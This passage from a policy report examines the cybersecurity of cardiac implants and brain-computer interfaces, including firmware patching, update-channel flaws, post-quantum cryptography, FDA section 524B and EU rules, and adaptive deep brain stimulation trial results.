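In April 2018 Abbott reported that about 0.62% of pacemaker updates had stalled in back-up mode. That was several times the 0.161% of updates that it had expected to end with the old firmware reloading. Its engineers resolved every case, and doctors reported no serious adverse events.

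Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) covered about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide. Complications occurred in 0.032% of them, or about 130 patients, and were mostly discomfort from the back-up pacing. About 16 patients (0.004%) needed another operation. This was close to the rate at which Abbott had predicted pacemakers would stop working, though the failures were of a different kind. The defibrillator patients needed operations because of an existing hardware fault that could leave the device stuck in back-up mode. Abbott was preparing programmer software to detect the fault in advance.

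Two years after the first firmware was released, those 406,000 updates had reached only about a quarter of Abbott's active heart implants. Woods and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 25% of pacemaker patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The two groups differ, but the similar figures suggest that many patients who declined the update at first never got it later. Woods and colleagues treat the case as a success, and it was one compared with operating on 465,000 people, but it left most patients with the old firmware.

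Doctors had a figure for the risk of the update but none for the risk of an attack. Fox Business summed up the problem in its headline, *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. Patients were no better able to compare the two risks. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, an experiment with 2,666 people, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues contrast the abstract and changing threats from hackers with the concrete benefits of a device. The defibrillator update had the advantage of also giving some patients a benefit unrelated to hacking, an alert that vibrates if the battery starts to fail early. Abbott said that combining the alert with the security fix did not increase the risk.

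Leaving part of a system unpatched can create a new hazard. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022), a press release from the publisher Elsevier, describes a woman whose defibrillator gave her a shock she did not need. Her doctors thought this probably happened because her implant still had old firmware while the equipment around it was newer. This is a single case, but BCI makers should take it seriously because a BCI's implant, decoder and apps may also change on different schedules. They need to test new software with the old implants that people still have.

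### When the update channel is the weakness

Anyone who can deliver an update can also deliver a malicious one. Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts also reported flaws in the CareLink 2090 and Encore 29901, Medtronic's programmers for heart implants. When CISA first published *Medtronic 2090 Carelink Programmer Vulnerabilities* in February 2018, Medtronic had found no new safety risks and planned to add checks on its own servers rather than update the product.

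A later version of the advisory described a worse flaw in how the programmers updated their software. They relied on a protected connection to Medtronic's update network, but when they downloaded an update, they did not check whether the connection was still in place, where the update had come from, or whether anyone had altered it. An intruder on the network could therefore have supplied false software to the programmers, which are used to set pacemakers. CISA gave this flaw a severity score of 7.1.

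The Star Tribune's *Medtronic cuts cyber access to vulnerable devices* (2018) reports that independent researchers showed at a security conference in August 2018 how flaws in two Medtronic device programmers could affect patient care. From 11 October, Medtronic shut off network updates for both models and used USB sticks instead, as it told hospitals in a letter (Medtronic, 2018). Its *CareLink 2090 and CareLink Encore 29901 programmers* (2018) reported no attack or patient harm. Medtronic restored the network in January 2020, more than 15 months after the shutoff, once it had patched the flaws.

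Shutting the channel was the right decision, but it meant that any other urgent repair to those programmers would have had to go out on USB sticks, clinic by clinic. A USB stick can also carry corrupted software, as the memory card in Medtronic's N'Vision programmer could.

The lasting remedy is for the maker to sign each update, using a private key *sk* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *F*) over the new firmware *F*. The device holds only the matching public key *pk* and installs *F* only if Verify(*pk*, *F*, *s*) succeeds. It then hardly matters whether the update arrives over a network or is carried by hand. A thief who takes a device apart finds only the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature, whereas the shared key behind a message authentication code can be used to forge updates. The device should also refuse old versions, since a flawed old release still has a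 valid signature.

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of neurotechnology security, recommends signed firmware for BCIs as one of several defences against tampering between the factory and the user. But anyone who steals the maker's private key can sign firmware for every implant of that model, so the company should keep the key on a separate machine and require more than one employee to approve each use.

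### Equipment that stays in the bedroom

Flaws can remain in home monitors for years, even though monitors are much easier to patch than implants. CISA's advisory *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025) covers two models that stored files unencrypted and had a built-in account with an empty password. An attacker would have needed to tamper with the monitor in person, and Medtronic rated the risk as low. Medtronic began sending automatic updates in June 2025, a month before the advisory.

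Medtronic (2025) announced the last of these updates in a 7 May 2026 revision of its bulletin. The revised list includes a vulnerability number from 2018. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2025-4397* (2026) the same day. It describes stored credentials that an attacker could recover and links the problem to advisories from 2018 and 2025. These records suggest that Medtronic took almost eight years to finish repairing a weakness made public in August 2018, though it may have reduced the danger in the meantime.

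The slow repair probably put few patients at risk, because an attacker had to get hold of the monitor and Medtronic says tampering would not directly harm anyone. Still, this was the easy kind of fix, made by a large company to equipment that plugs into the wall. A monitor left in a cupboard after its owner got a new one won't have received the fix.

### When nobody is left to send the patch

The California company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that stimulates the eye's remaining nerve cells using images from a camera in a pair of glasses. More than 350 blind people received one. The company stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that one user, Jeroen Perk, lost his artificial vision when his external processor broke and got no support from the company. They also reported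 that another user could not get the information his doctors wanted before giving him an MRI scan.

There is no public report of anyone hacking an Argus II, but the case matters for security because a patch requires people who can receive the report of a flaw, understand the code, and sign the update with the manufacturer's key. A company can lose all of them in one round of layoffs, while its implants remain in patients. US law has required makers of new connected devices to plan for updates since March 2023, when the provision the FDA calls section 524B took effect. That requirement does little once a manufacturer has no engineers left to carry out the plan.

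Signed firmware makes this worse, because if the private key is lost when the company closes, no hospital or volunteer can fix the implant's firmware. If the company publishes the key as it closes, anyone can sign firmware that the implant will accept. A better plan is to deposit the key, the source code and the test equipment with an independent body while the company is still solvent, along with enough money to keep a few people on call. For a BCI, the deposit should also include the software that trains the decoder, because the implant is useless to its owner if nothing can interpret the signals it records.

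Small companies will rightly object that such a fund is expensive and that investors will not pay to prepare for a company's failure. The fund would probably also delay some devices. But patients in a trial of a permanent implant accept a risk that lasts longer than the company's funding, and someone else should pay to cover it.

### Keys that must last as long as the patient

An implant's cryptography has to stay secure for as long as the implant is in the body, which is a long time for a cipher to last. DES, the cipher that Marie Moe was unhappy to find in Biotronik's monitoring system, became a US standard in 1977. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days.

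A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key methods that most systems now use to agree on keys and sign software. An attacker could use one to forge an implant's firmware only if it existed while the implant was still in use. Encrypted data is already at risk, because an eavesdropper can record it today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Bagley and colleagues call this "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and say biomedical security has paid it little attention.

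Encrypted data is at risk from future quantum computers if *x* + *y* > *z*, an inequality due to the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Here *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years until the maker has replaced the vulnerable encryption, and *z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. Suppose a BCI stays in use for ten years with encryption that nobody can change, and its owner wants her recordings kept private for 40 years after that. The encryption is adequate only if no such computer appears for 50 years, which few cryptographers would promise.

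Quantum computers weaken methods based on a shared secret key much less than they weaken public-key methods. The best general quantum attack reduces the work of guessing a *k*-bit key from about 2^*k* steps to about 2^(*k*/2), so guessing a 256-bit key remains infeasible. A pacemaker that authenticates commands with a message authentication code could therefore keep that part of its design, but key agreement and firmware signatures are at risk.

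In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first three cryptography standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. A draft plan from that November proposed ending approval of the older public-key methods after 2035, and governments may well want to move faster. A pacemaker implanted in 2027 could easily still be working in 2037, after the proposed cutoff.

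An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older kind. That would be a burden on every radio command, but it is trivial for a firmware update every few years. The new signature methods are also young, and cryptographers could still find weaknesses in them, so an implant should be able to accept new algorithms after surgery. Because those algorithms would arrive as a firmware update, the signature check has to keep working even if everything else fails. A cautious maker could require two signatures on each update, one from ML-DSA and one from SLH-DSA, because they rest on different mathematics and a single discovery is unlikely to break both.

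Encryption doesn't protect recordings from someone who holds them legitimately. Bagley and colleagues describe a variant of the harvesting problem in which the adversary already has readable brain data and waits for better decoders. They cite a study that identified more than fifty classes of mental process from brain scans archived for unrelated purposes, and other studies that matched supposedly anonymous heart traces and chest X-rays to individuals. Recognising a class of mental process in a scan reveals far less than reading somebody's thoughts would, and recordings from one person's electrodes may be hard to interpret without knowing how that person's decoder was trained. But a BCI company will often have both the recordings and that training information, and if it fails, its creditors may regard the recordings as something to sell. The company can avoid this by deleting raw recordings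 as soon as the decoder no longer needs them.

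## Cybersecurity as a condition of sale

Until March 2023, no US statute specifically required makers of connected implants to plan for security flaws. The FDA had advised them to do so since 2014, and Congress turned the core of that advice into law. The duty begins when a company applies to sell a device, a stage that most implanted BCIs have not reached.

### From advice to law

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014) addressed most of the weaknesses that researchers had found in implants and pumps. The agency advised makers to limit access to trusted users, to avoid using the same password in every unit, and to let a device install only software whose source it can check. It added that security should not unreasonably hinder access to devices meant for emergencies. All of this was optional, because "should" in FDA guidance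 means that something is suggested but not required.

Under older law, federal quality rules required makers to analyse risks and validate their software, and the FDA treated security as part of that work. Its 2017 warning letter to Abbott about the St. Jude implants relied on those rules. But the rules included nothing about security patches or reports from outside researchers, so companies could dispute what they had to do.

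In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as part of a spending law. The section took effect on 29 March 2023. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FDA gave companies until 1 October that year before it would refuse an application outright for omitting the new security information.

The FDA has revised its advice three times since the law passed. In September 2023 it replaced the 2014 guidance but, because of the timing, left out its interpretation of section 524B. It published that interpretation as a draft in March 2024 and added it to the guidance as a new chapter in June 2025, as RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again* reported. The current version, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dates from 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*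 (2026) describes the latest changes as mainly matching the text to new quality management rules, so the security advice hardly changed.

### What the law requires

Section 524B, published in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to any company that seeks FDA permission to sell a "cyber device". The company must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities once the device is in use. The plan must cover coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees with the company on when to publish it. The company must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and make patches available.

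Manufacturers must also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software components in a product, including those the company bought or downloaded. When the Log4j flaw became public in 2021, a manufacturer with SBOMs could have searched them for Log4j instead of examining each product.

Much of what lawyers and consultants call "FDA requirements" is still advice:

| Subject | Section 524B requires | The FDA recommends |
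|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability plan | A plan in the application, including coordinated disclosure | Naming the staff responsible and testing security periodically |
| Patches | Making them available on a justified regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks | Stating how quickly updates can reach devices |
| SBOM | Giving it to the FDA | Giving users a current, machine-readable copy |
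| Attempts to break in by hired testers | No specific duty | Reporting who tested the device, for how long, and how independent they were |
| Authentication of commands | No specific duty | Cryptographic checks, plus a physical action for operations that could cause harm |

Congress did not require makers to authenticate commands, although missing authentication is the most common flaw in the hacked implants described in this report. The FDA can still refuse to approve a device without authentication. The agency interprets the law as making security part of the safety and effectiveness an applicant must demonstrate, and it calls authentication schemes that rely on an undisclosed message format "inherently weak". An applicant with an unauthenticated radio link would have to convince reviewers that something else protects the patient. The FDA's advice therefore has a lot of influence before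 approval, but less afterwards.

Section 524B requires companies to make patches available but sets no target for how many patients receive them. Abbott's firmware had reached only about a quarter of its active heart implants after two years, and a similar result today would not in itself violate the law.

### Which devices count

A device counts as a cyber device only if it includes software that the applicant has validated, installed or authorised, "has the ability to connect to the internet", and has technological characteristics that the applicant chose or approved and that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

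The software condition excludes very few devices, because the FDA counts firmware and programmable circuits as software. Because the condition refers to the applicant, it probably excludes software that patients add themselves, such as a looper's dosing program, though the pump itself would still count. The vulnerability condition also excludes few devices, since almost any connected software could have a flaw. Most disputes would therefore be about whether a device can connect to the internet. The FDA includes devices that can connect by any means, even unintentionally, and its examples are cloud connections, radio links, magnetic induction and sockets such as USB ports.

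The FDA counts magnetic induction as a way of connecting to the internet, and its example is a link between an implant and a programmer. This covers a neurostimulator that communicates only through a coil held against the skin, although its signal travels a few centimetres and most people wouldn't call that an internet connection. The engineering argument for this is good, because the programmer may itself be on a network, as Medtronic's heart programmers were.

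The legal argument is weaker. Congress wrote "internet", and a maker could argue that only the external programmer connects to it. Since 2024, US courts have stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. But the question may never reach a judge, because few companies would sue the FDA over a definition while waiting for it to approve their product.

The FDA's cybersecurity requirements clearly cover a BCI that pairs with a phone over Bluetooth, because the phone is on the internet. The extent of the company's duties is harder to determine. The FDA treats the other equipment and update servers that a company controls as related systems, so the company has to secure and patch them. It can't patch the phone's operating system, which belongs to Apple or Google. The FDA asks companies to consider the risks such systems create and to add their own protections. In practice,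 the implant should stay safe even if the phone is compromised.

In the third case, the implant sends brain recordings to a company's server, where a decoder turns them into speech. Software can be a medical device on its own, so a decoder that a paralysed woman relies on to speak probably counts as one wherever it runs. The FDA also asks applicants to show how one attack could harm many patients at once. This is relevant here because an intruder on the server could make the decoder produce false speech for all its users.

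Cloud decoders also show where these rules are out of date. An SBOM lists software components, and Congress did not specify whether a trained model is one. A company that builds its decoder on a downloaded model could list every software library but omit the model that chooses the words. The FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect security include a new algorithm that doesn't change the software's structure or connections. A retrained decoder could fit that description and so need only brief security paperwork, even if somebody had tampered with its training data. The agency has a separate procedure for planned model changes, the predetermined change control plan, but security isn't its main purpose.

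### Thirty days, sixty days

The term "uncontrolled risks" in section 524B comes from guidance that the FDA issued in December 2016 for devices already in use. When a maker learns of a vulnerability, it rates how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death. The risk is controlled if the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptable given any protections already in place. Otherwise it is uncontrolled, and the maker should fix it as quickly as possible. The FDA wants makers to choose one of the two categories even in borderline cases.

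Under this method, the maker rates how feasible an attack is, not how often one happens. This partly avoids a problem doctors faced with Abbott's pacemakers, when they had to decide whether to update them though nobody knew how likely an attack was. In one of the FDA's examples, a researcher finds that a fixed password would let an outsider reprogram a pacemaker or defibrillator. Nobody is known to have used the flaw, and exploiting it is only moderately easy, but the risk still counts as uncontrolled because the patient could die.

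Under this guidance, loss of privacy does not count as patient harm. A flaw that exposed all of a BCI's recordings but left the device working normally would therefore be a controlled risk, which the maker could fix in a routine update. That may have been sensible for pacemakers in 2016, but it seems wrong for a device whose recordings can contain what its user was trying to say.

The guidance also contains two time limits that are easy to mistake for patching deadlines. Makers normally have to report to the FDA when they correct a device to reduce a risk to health. The agency offered not to enforce that duty for an uncontrolled vulnerability if four conditions hold:

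- The maker knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, describes interim protections and has a plan for a fix.
- Within 60 days, it distributes a fix that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
- It belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about threats.

A maker that takes 61 days loses this relief and has to file a report. It has not missed a legal deadline for the patch, since Section 524B does not specify a number of days. However, the FDA warns that leaving an uncontrolled risk in place may itself violate the law.

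Sixty days is a short time to patch an implant. St. Jude took more than twice as long to patch its home monitors, and some of the Conexus patches took years. The guidance allows a protection outside the device to serve as a long-term solution in some circumstances, if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. But in the FDA's example of a device disconnected from a hospital network, the maker decides this is not workable in the long term and still distributes a patch within 60 days. Implants probably need some flexibility, since a firmware update rushed to meet the deadline could harm more patients than the flaw.

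### Implants in clinical trials

Before a company can sell a high-risk implant, it has to test the device in people under an investigational device exemption (IDE), which is FDA permission to use an unapproved device in a study. Most implanted BCIs are still at this stage. Section 524B applies to five kinds of application to market a device, including premarket approval, the review of evidence for the highest-risk devices. The IDE is not one of them. The 2016 guidance also explicitly excludes investigational devices.

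The FDA has partly filled the gap with advice. In 2014 it mentioned IDEs only in a footnote, noting that makers might also apply its principles to them. Its 2026 guidance has an appendix on them. The FDA recommends that applicants supply an SBOM and diagrams showing the whole system, how one attack could affect several patients, and how updates reach the device. It asks for more detailed diagrams of functions that could endanger someone, such as programming an implant. It also wants the consent form to mention cybersecurity risks.

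At this stage, the FDA does not specifically request items such as the threat model, the security risk assessment, test results or the plan for handling vulnerabilities later, though it says these "could be helpful". A company can therefore follow the advice for its first human trial without sending the FDA evidence that anyone has tested whether the device can be hacked.

A trial participant may keep a prototype in her head for years, so it shouldn't be as crude as one that stays on a bench until engineers replace it. There is still a reasonable argument for asking less of a trial than of a device on sale, though most of it concerns the device rather than the person. The design will change, the participants are few, and heavy paperwork could delay a treatment for people who have no other. The FDA also reviews the whole study and can refuse permission if the risks are too great, and sponsors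 have to report unexpected harms.

Each trial also needs approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that protects participants. Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues (2025) write in *Mind the gap* that most of these boards have no cybersecurity experts and may not realise that a BCI can be hacked as well as leak data. This is their informed judgement, not a survey finding, and some of them are from a company that runs such reviews. It is plausible because few boards see many BCI trials, and Wilkins and colleagues report that finding a qualified outside expert takes time and can delay a study.

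The shortage weakens the consent form, the one protection that participants see for themselves. The company writes the form's paragraph about hacking, and the board checks it. If nobody on the board can judge whether the link to the implant is well protected, they can confirm that the paragraph exists and is readable, but not that it is accurate. The FDA's reviewers know more about security, but without test results they have to rely largely on the company's diagrams.

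As a modest remedy, the FDA could request a threat model and an independent test for any trial implant that can stimulate the brain or accept new firmware by radio. A competent company will have done most of this work already. The FDA could do this without waiting for Congress, although only Congress can add the IDE to section 524B.

### The European rules

The European Union put security into its general law on medical devices earlier than the United States did. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also specify the security measures needed to run the software as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. Before an implant can be sold, a notified body (a certification organisation designated by a government) checks that it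 complies. An EU advisory group published more detailed cybersecurity guidance in December 2019, but like the FDA's, it isn't binding.

The European duties are broader and vaguer. The regulation does not mention an SBOM or a patching cycle, so much depends on the notified body. The regulation's rules for trials are better. A device in a clinical investigation must meet the safety requirements except in the respects that the study is testing, and even there the sponsor must take every precaution. A trial of whether a decoder can restore speech isn't testing whether strangers can take control of it, so the security requirements should apply in full. However, ethics committees and national authorities may not check this carefully.

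The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets detailed duties that the Medical Device Regulation lacks. Makers of most connected products will have to draw up an SBOM and provide security updates for a stated support period, and since September 2026 they have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. But the act excludes products covered by the device regulation, to avoid two sets of rules for one device. As a result, the maker of a connected doorbell has a more specific duty to report an exploited flaw than the maker of a pacemaker, which must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A flaw that has not yet endangered anyone may not count as a serious incident.

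The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulation, which divides brain devices in an odd way. The medical rules cover an implanted BCI for a paralysed patient. They also cover a headset that sends current through the skull, even if the company sells it for concentration or gaming, because the EU added non-medical brain stimulators to the device regulation. A gaming headset that only records brain signals comes under the Cyber Resilience Act instead. Its maker will have to handle vulnerabilities for customers using a software bill of materials (SBOM), a process that the law does not spell out for implants.

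### Who enforces the rules

The FDA has the most power before a device is sold. It can decline to review an application that lacks the required security information, or review it and reject it. In one of the agency's examples, new alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. The FDA would probably reject the software if the company could not show that it was safe, even if older software without that encryption was already on sale.

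A company that fails to maintain its security processes after the sale commits a prohibited act under the same statute, according to *From Vulnerability to Violation* by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The government can then go to court, but that is slower than withholding approval, and the company is already earning money from the device.

In the best-known recent case, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle claims under a different law, the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover money from anyone who obtains federal funds by deception, and a whistleblower can start the case and share the proceeds. A whistleblower had alleged that Illumina ignored vulnerabilities in products it sold to federal agencies and misrepresented their security. The FDA had warned laboratories about a flaw in the company's instruments in 2022. Most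 of the earlier cybersecurity settlements under the Act involved other kinds of contractor, such as the defence company Raytheon, which, together with a successor business, agreed in 2025 to pay $8.4 million.

The settlement did not establish that Illumina was liable. As Morgan Lewis points out, the allegations concerned the older quality rules, not section 524B. Section 524B could make such cases easier, because a company now makes specific statements about security to the FDA, and an employee who knows they are false can report them.

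The False Claims Act is a threat mainly to BCI companies that sell implants to government hospitals or take federal research grants. A company that runs its trials entirely on investors' money has made no claim on federal funds, so the Act gives the government little basis for a case against it, however insecure its implant is.

### Are the rules too late?

One view is that the United States now has roughly the right rules and only needs to enforce them. The strongest support for this view is that section 524B covers applications to change existing products as well as applications for new ones. A company that wants approval for a significant change to an old pacemaker must meet the security requirements, even if the change has nothing to do with security. For a minor change, the company files less paperwork but must still provide an SBOM and disclose any critical vulnerabilities. Makers of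 heart implants change their products often, so many old designs should come under the law within a few years. The rules also don't discourage ordinary repairs, because the FDA typically does not need to review a change made only to strengthen security.

One objection is that the law doesn't cover devices approved before it took effect if nobody changes them. Suppose a company won approval for a pacemaker in 2022 and sells it unaltered until 2028, and each unit lasts ten years. The last patient would still have it in 2038, 15 years after the law took effect. Morgan Lewis also observes that the FDA has not explained how a device too old to accept patches could meet section 524B, and that the statute makes no exception for such devices. A company that sells one may decide not to improve it, since any change that needs approval would expose a problem the company can't fix.

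Congress preserved the FDA's existing authority over devices approved before the law, and the 2016 guidance applies to them, so the agency can act against an old implant that is dangerously insecure. But the firmware in Medtronic's old MiniMed pumps could not have been updated even if the FDA had ordered it. For such devices, the useful remedies are a clear warning and a replacement the patient can afford, but section 524B doesn't require either.

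The critics are therefore right about pacemakers and pumps, at least for another decade. Their objection applies much less to BCIs, because hardly anyone has an old one. The US law's main weakness for BCIs is that it starts at the point of sale. A woman who receives an implant in a 2026 trial could still have it in 2034, when the company may be selling a better-protected model. Section 524B would require the company to make patches available for the model on sale, but it is doubtful that this duty would extend to hers.

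## Read access, write access and limits on stimulation

Implant makers have the same security duties under Section 524B whether their device only records from the brain or also stimulates it. The possible harm differs greatly between the two, and it also depends on how much the device lets a model decide and what stops the model when it is wrong.

### Recording and stimulating

Read access is the ability to obtain a person's neural signals or a decoder's interpretation of them. Write access is the ability to change those signals, and it requires a circuit that can deliver current. An implant without that circuit cannot give anyone write access, even if its software fails completely. If an implant has the circuit but its software leaves it off, a software change could turn it on, so security reviewers should treat the implant as having write access.

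The longest safety record for recording implants comes from BrainGate, a US trial of electrodes in the motor cortex. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (2023) reports 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, among 14 people over 12,203 days. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, note that 35 of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the connector that passed through the scalp. These results are reassuring about the hardware, but they are less informative about what a bad decoder could do at home, because participants mostly used the system in supervised research sessions.

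Losing read access can itself be a serious harm. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used a fully implanted BCI at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control eventually became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault, and she stopped using the device seven and a half years after surgery.

### How much the model decides

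The table ranks systems by the authority they give to a model.

| What the model decides | Access | Examples | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a cursor moves, or when it clicks | Read | BrainGate, Neuralink, Synchron | In trials |
| Which words the user meant, with help from a language model | Read | Experimental speech interfaces | In trials |
| When or how strongly to stimulate, within settings a clinician chose | Read and write | NeuroPace's responsive neurostimulator, Medtronic's adaptive deep brain stimulation | Approved |
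| Which pattern of pulses will produce a touch or an image | Write, sometimes with read | Learned models for artificial touch or sight | Stimulation in small trials, learned models mostly in simulation |
| Whether to stimulate at all, and for what purpose | Read and write | A general AI model connected to an implant | Hypothetical |

A cursor decoder has the least authority. Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, has 16 electrodes on a stent in a large vein beside the motor cortex. *Brain-computer interface*, an April 2026 update for clinicians, describes its use by four people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis. Neuralink's electrodes enter the cortex itself. With either implant, the user sees the result at once and can correct a wrong click, unless it has already sent an email or a payment.

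Speech interfaces usually add a language model. The decoder estimates which sounds the user is attempting, and the language model favours word sequences that people commonly use. A typical system picks the sentence *W* with the highest value of

log P(*X* | *W*) + *λ* log P(*W*).

Here *X* is the recorded brain activity, P(*X* | *W*) measures how well the sentence *W* fits it, P(*W*) measures how common the sentence is, and *λ* is the weight the designers give to the language model. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a man with ALS could speak through such a system with about 97% of words correct, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. But the language model also biases errors towards common sentences. When the recording is noisy, a user who wants to say something unusual may get a fluent sentence she did not intend, and her listener has no reason to doubt it. A decoder without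 a language model would more often produce obvious nonsense.

Paradromics is testing its Connexus implant in an early feasibility study of communication and computer control, and participants will be able to connect their own laptops and phones (Shryock, 2026, *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*).

The approved devices with write access contain some of the simplest models in the table. NeuroPace's neurostimulator, which the FDA approved for epilepsy in 2013, controls only the timing of pulses that a clinician has specified. Medtronic's system compares one measurement with one or two thresholds. Medtronic (2025) nevertheless called its US approval the largest-ever commercial launch of BCI technology, because more than 40,000 people had received its Percept implants. That figure counts recipients whether or not they use the adaptive feature.

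Artificial touch needs more varied stimulation. In a 2021 study by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues, a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through one set of electrodes and felt its grip through another. With the added sensation, his median time on grasping tasks fell from about 21 seconds to 10. A fixed rule turned the force on the robot's fingers into stimulation. A learned model could instead search for patterns that feel more natural. The Argus II retinal implant also used fixed rules, but researchers are trying learned models for visual implants, mostly in simulation.

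No implant seems to let a general AI model request stimulation. Paradromics' long-term plans include direct interaction with AI, sensory feedback and treatments for mental health, Shryock reports, but the company has not said that it would combine them. If someone did, a user might tell an AI assistant to help her get through a difficult meeting, and the assistant might request mood-lifting stimulation from her implant. That request could be a bad idea even though it came from an authenticated program acting for an authorised user. In every approved device, by contrast, a clinician has already decided what the stimulation is for.

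### From a brain signal to a pulse

Medtronic's adaptive system is the most useful one to study in detail because the company and the FDA have published a lot about it. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024), written partly by Medtronic employees, explains how it works.

Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease has a brain implant, and his medication is wearing off. The implant's electrodes pick up the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of many nearby neurons. The implant samples this signal 250 times a second and measures its power in a 5-hertz-wide band that his neurologist has chosen from between 8 and 30 hertz. In many patients, high power in this range accompanies stiffness and slowness.

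The implant then compares the power with two thresholds. It raises the current when the power is above the upper threshold, reduces it when the power is below the lower one, and leaves it unchanged in between. The default increase takes two and a half minutes and the default decrease takes five, so the man's stimulation rises gradually until the power falls or his next tablet takes effect. A faster mode uses a single threshold and can move the current from one end of its range to the other in a quarter of a second.

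The current can never leave a range that the neurologist has set. If the controller asks for *I*_req, the implant delivers

*I* = min(*U*, max(*L*, *I*_req)),

where *L* and *U* are the lower and upper limits for that patient. The whole loop runs inside the implant, so it needs no phone, server or network connection, and an outage at Medtronic would not stop the man's therapy.

However, the neurologist sets *L* and *U* with the programmer, and anyone who controls the programmer can change them. The limits protect the patient from controller errors but not from a corrupted tablet like the ones Medtronic warned about in 2020. A maker can add a cap that no programmer can raise, but the cap has to be high enough for every patient. *A New Implantable Closed-Loop Clinical Neural Interface*, a 2021 paper on a different closed-loop implant, notes that commercial stimulators have a much wider output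 range than people with Parkinson's disease need.

The controller can also react to the wrong signal. Heartbeats and movement create electrical noise, which Medtronic's device reduces by averaging the signal and ignoring brief changes. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports that when clinicians set up the commercial system for eight patients, some of its adjustments still followed noise instead of brain activity. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) notes that in patients with two separate neurostimulators, one device could sense the other's pulses and adjust its own output in response. The labelling therefore tells clinicians not to use the adaptive feature in these patients. Authenticating commands would not prevent either fault, just as it would not stop an insulin pump from acting on false glucose readings.

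Many patients already had the adaptive controller in their bodies before the FDA approved it. Medtronic had built it into the Percept's firmware but disabled it, and in 2025 a new version of the clinician's app could turn it on without surgery. The model's control over a patient's brain can therefore increase long after the operation. The only cybersecurity document in the FDA summary's list of guidance for the software review dates from 2005. That is odd for a closed-loop brain implant approved two years after section 524B took effect, but it does not prove that the security review was outdated, because a public summary covers only part of an application.

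### What the main trial found

Most of the evidence for adaptive stimulation comes from ADAPT-PD, a Medtronic trial at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) gives the main results for 68 people. Another 17 participants had leads that can steer the current in one direction.

All participants already had a Percept implant and were doing well on continuous stimulation. They spent about a month on their usual settings, and then clinicians took up to two months to adjust the adaptive modes. Participants who found both modes acceptable used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. The others used the one mode that suited them. Participants recorded their "good" hours in diaries, meaning hours when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome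 involuntary movements. Adaptive stimulation counted as successful for a participant if it gave them at most two fewer good hours a day than continuous stimulation.

| Result | Slower mode, two thresholds | Faster mode, one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Participants evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Successes | 91% | 79% |
| Successes, including people who found the mode unacceptable during set-up | 79% | 64% |
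| Average change in good hours per day | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Preferred it to continuous stimulation | 28 of 40 | 22 of 33 |

These results are encouraging for the slower mode, but the trial was weaker than its size suggests. Participants knew when they were receiving adaptive stimulation, and continuous stimulation always came first, so expectation or the passage of time could explain some of the gain. The FDA found a statistical flaw in the original definition of success, which was replaced only after the data had been collected, too late for a formal test. Only 45 of the 68 participants reached the evaluation. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, attributes the losses to intolerance or poor signals, although the FDA's breakdown shows that a few people left for reasons such as travel.

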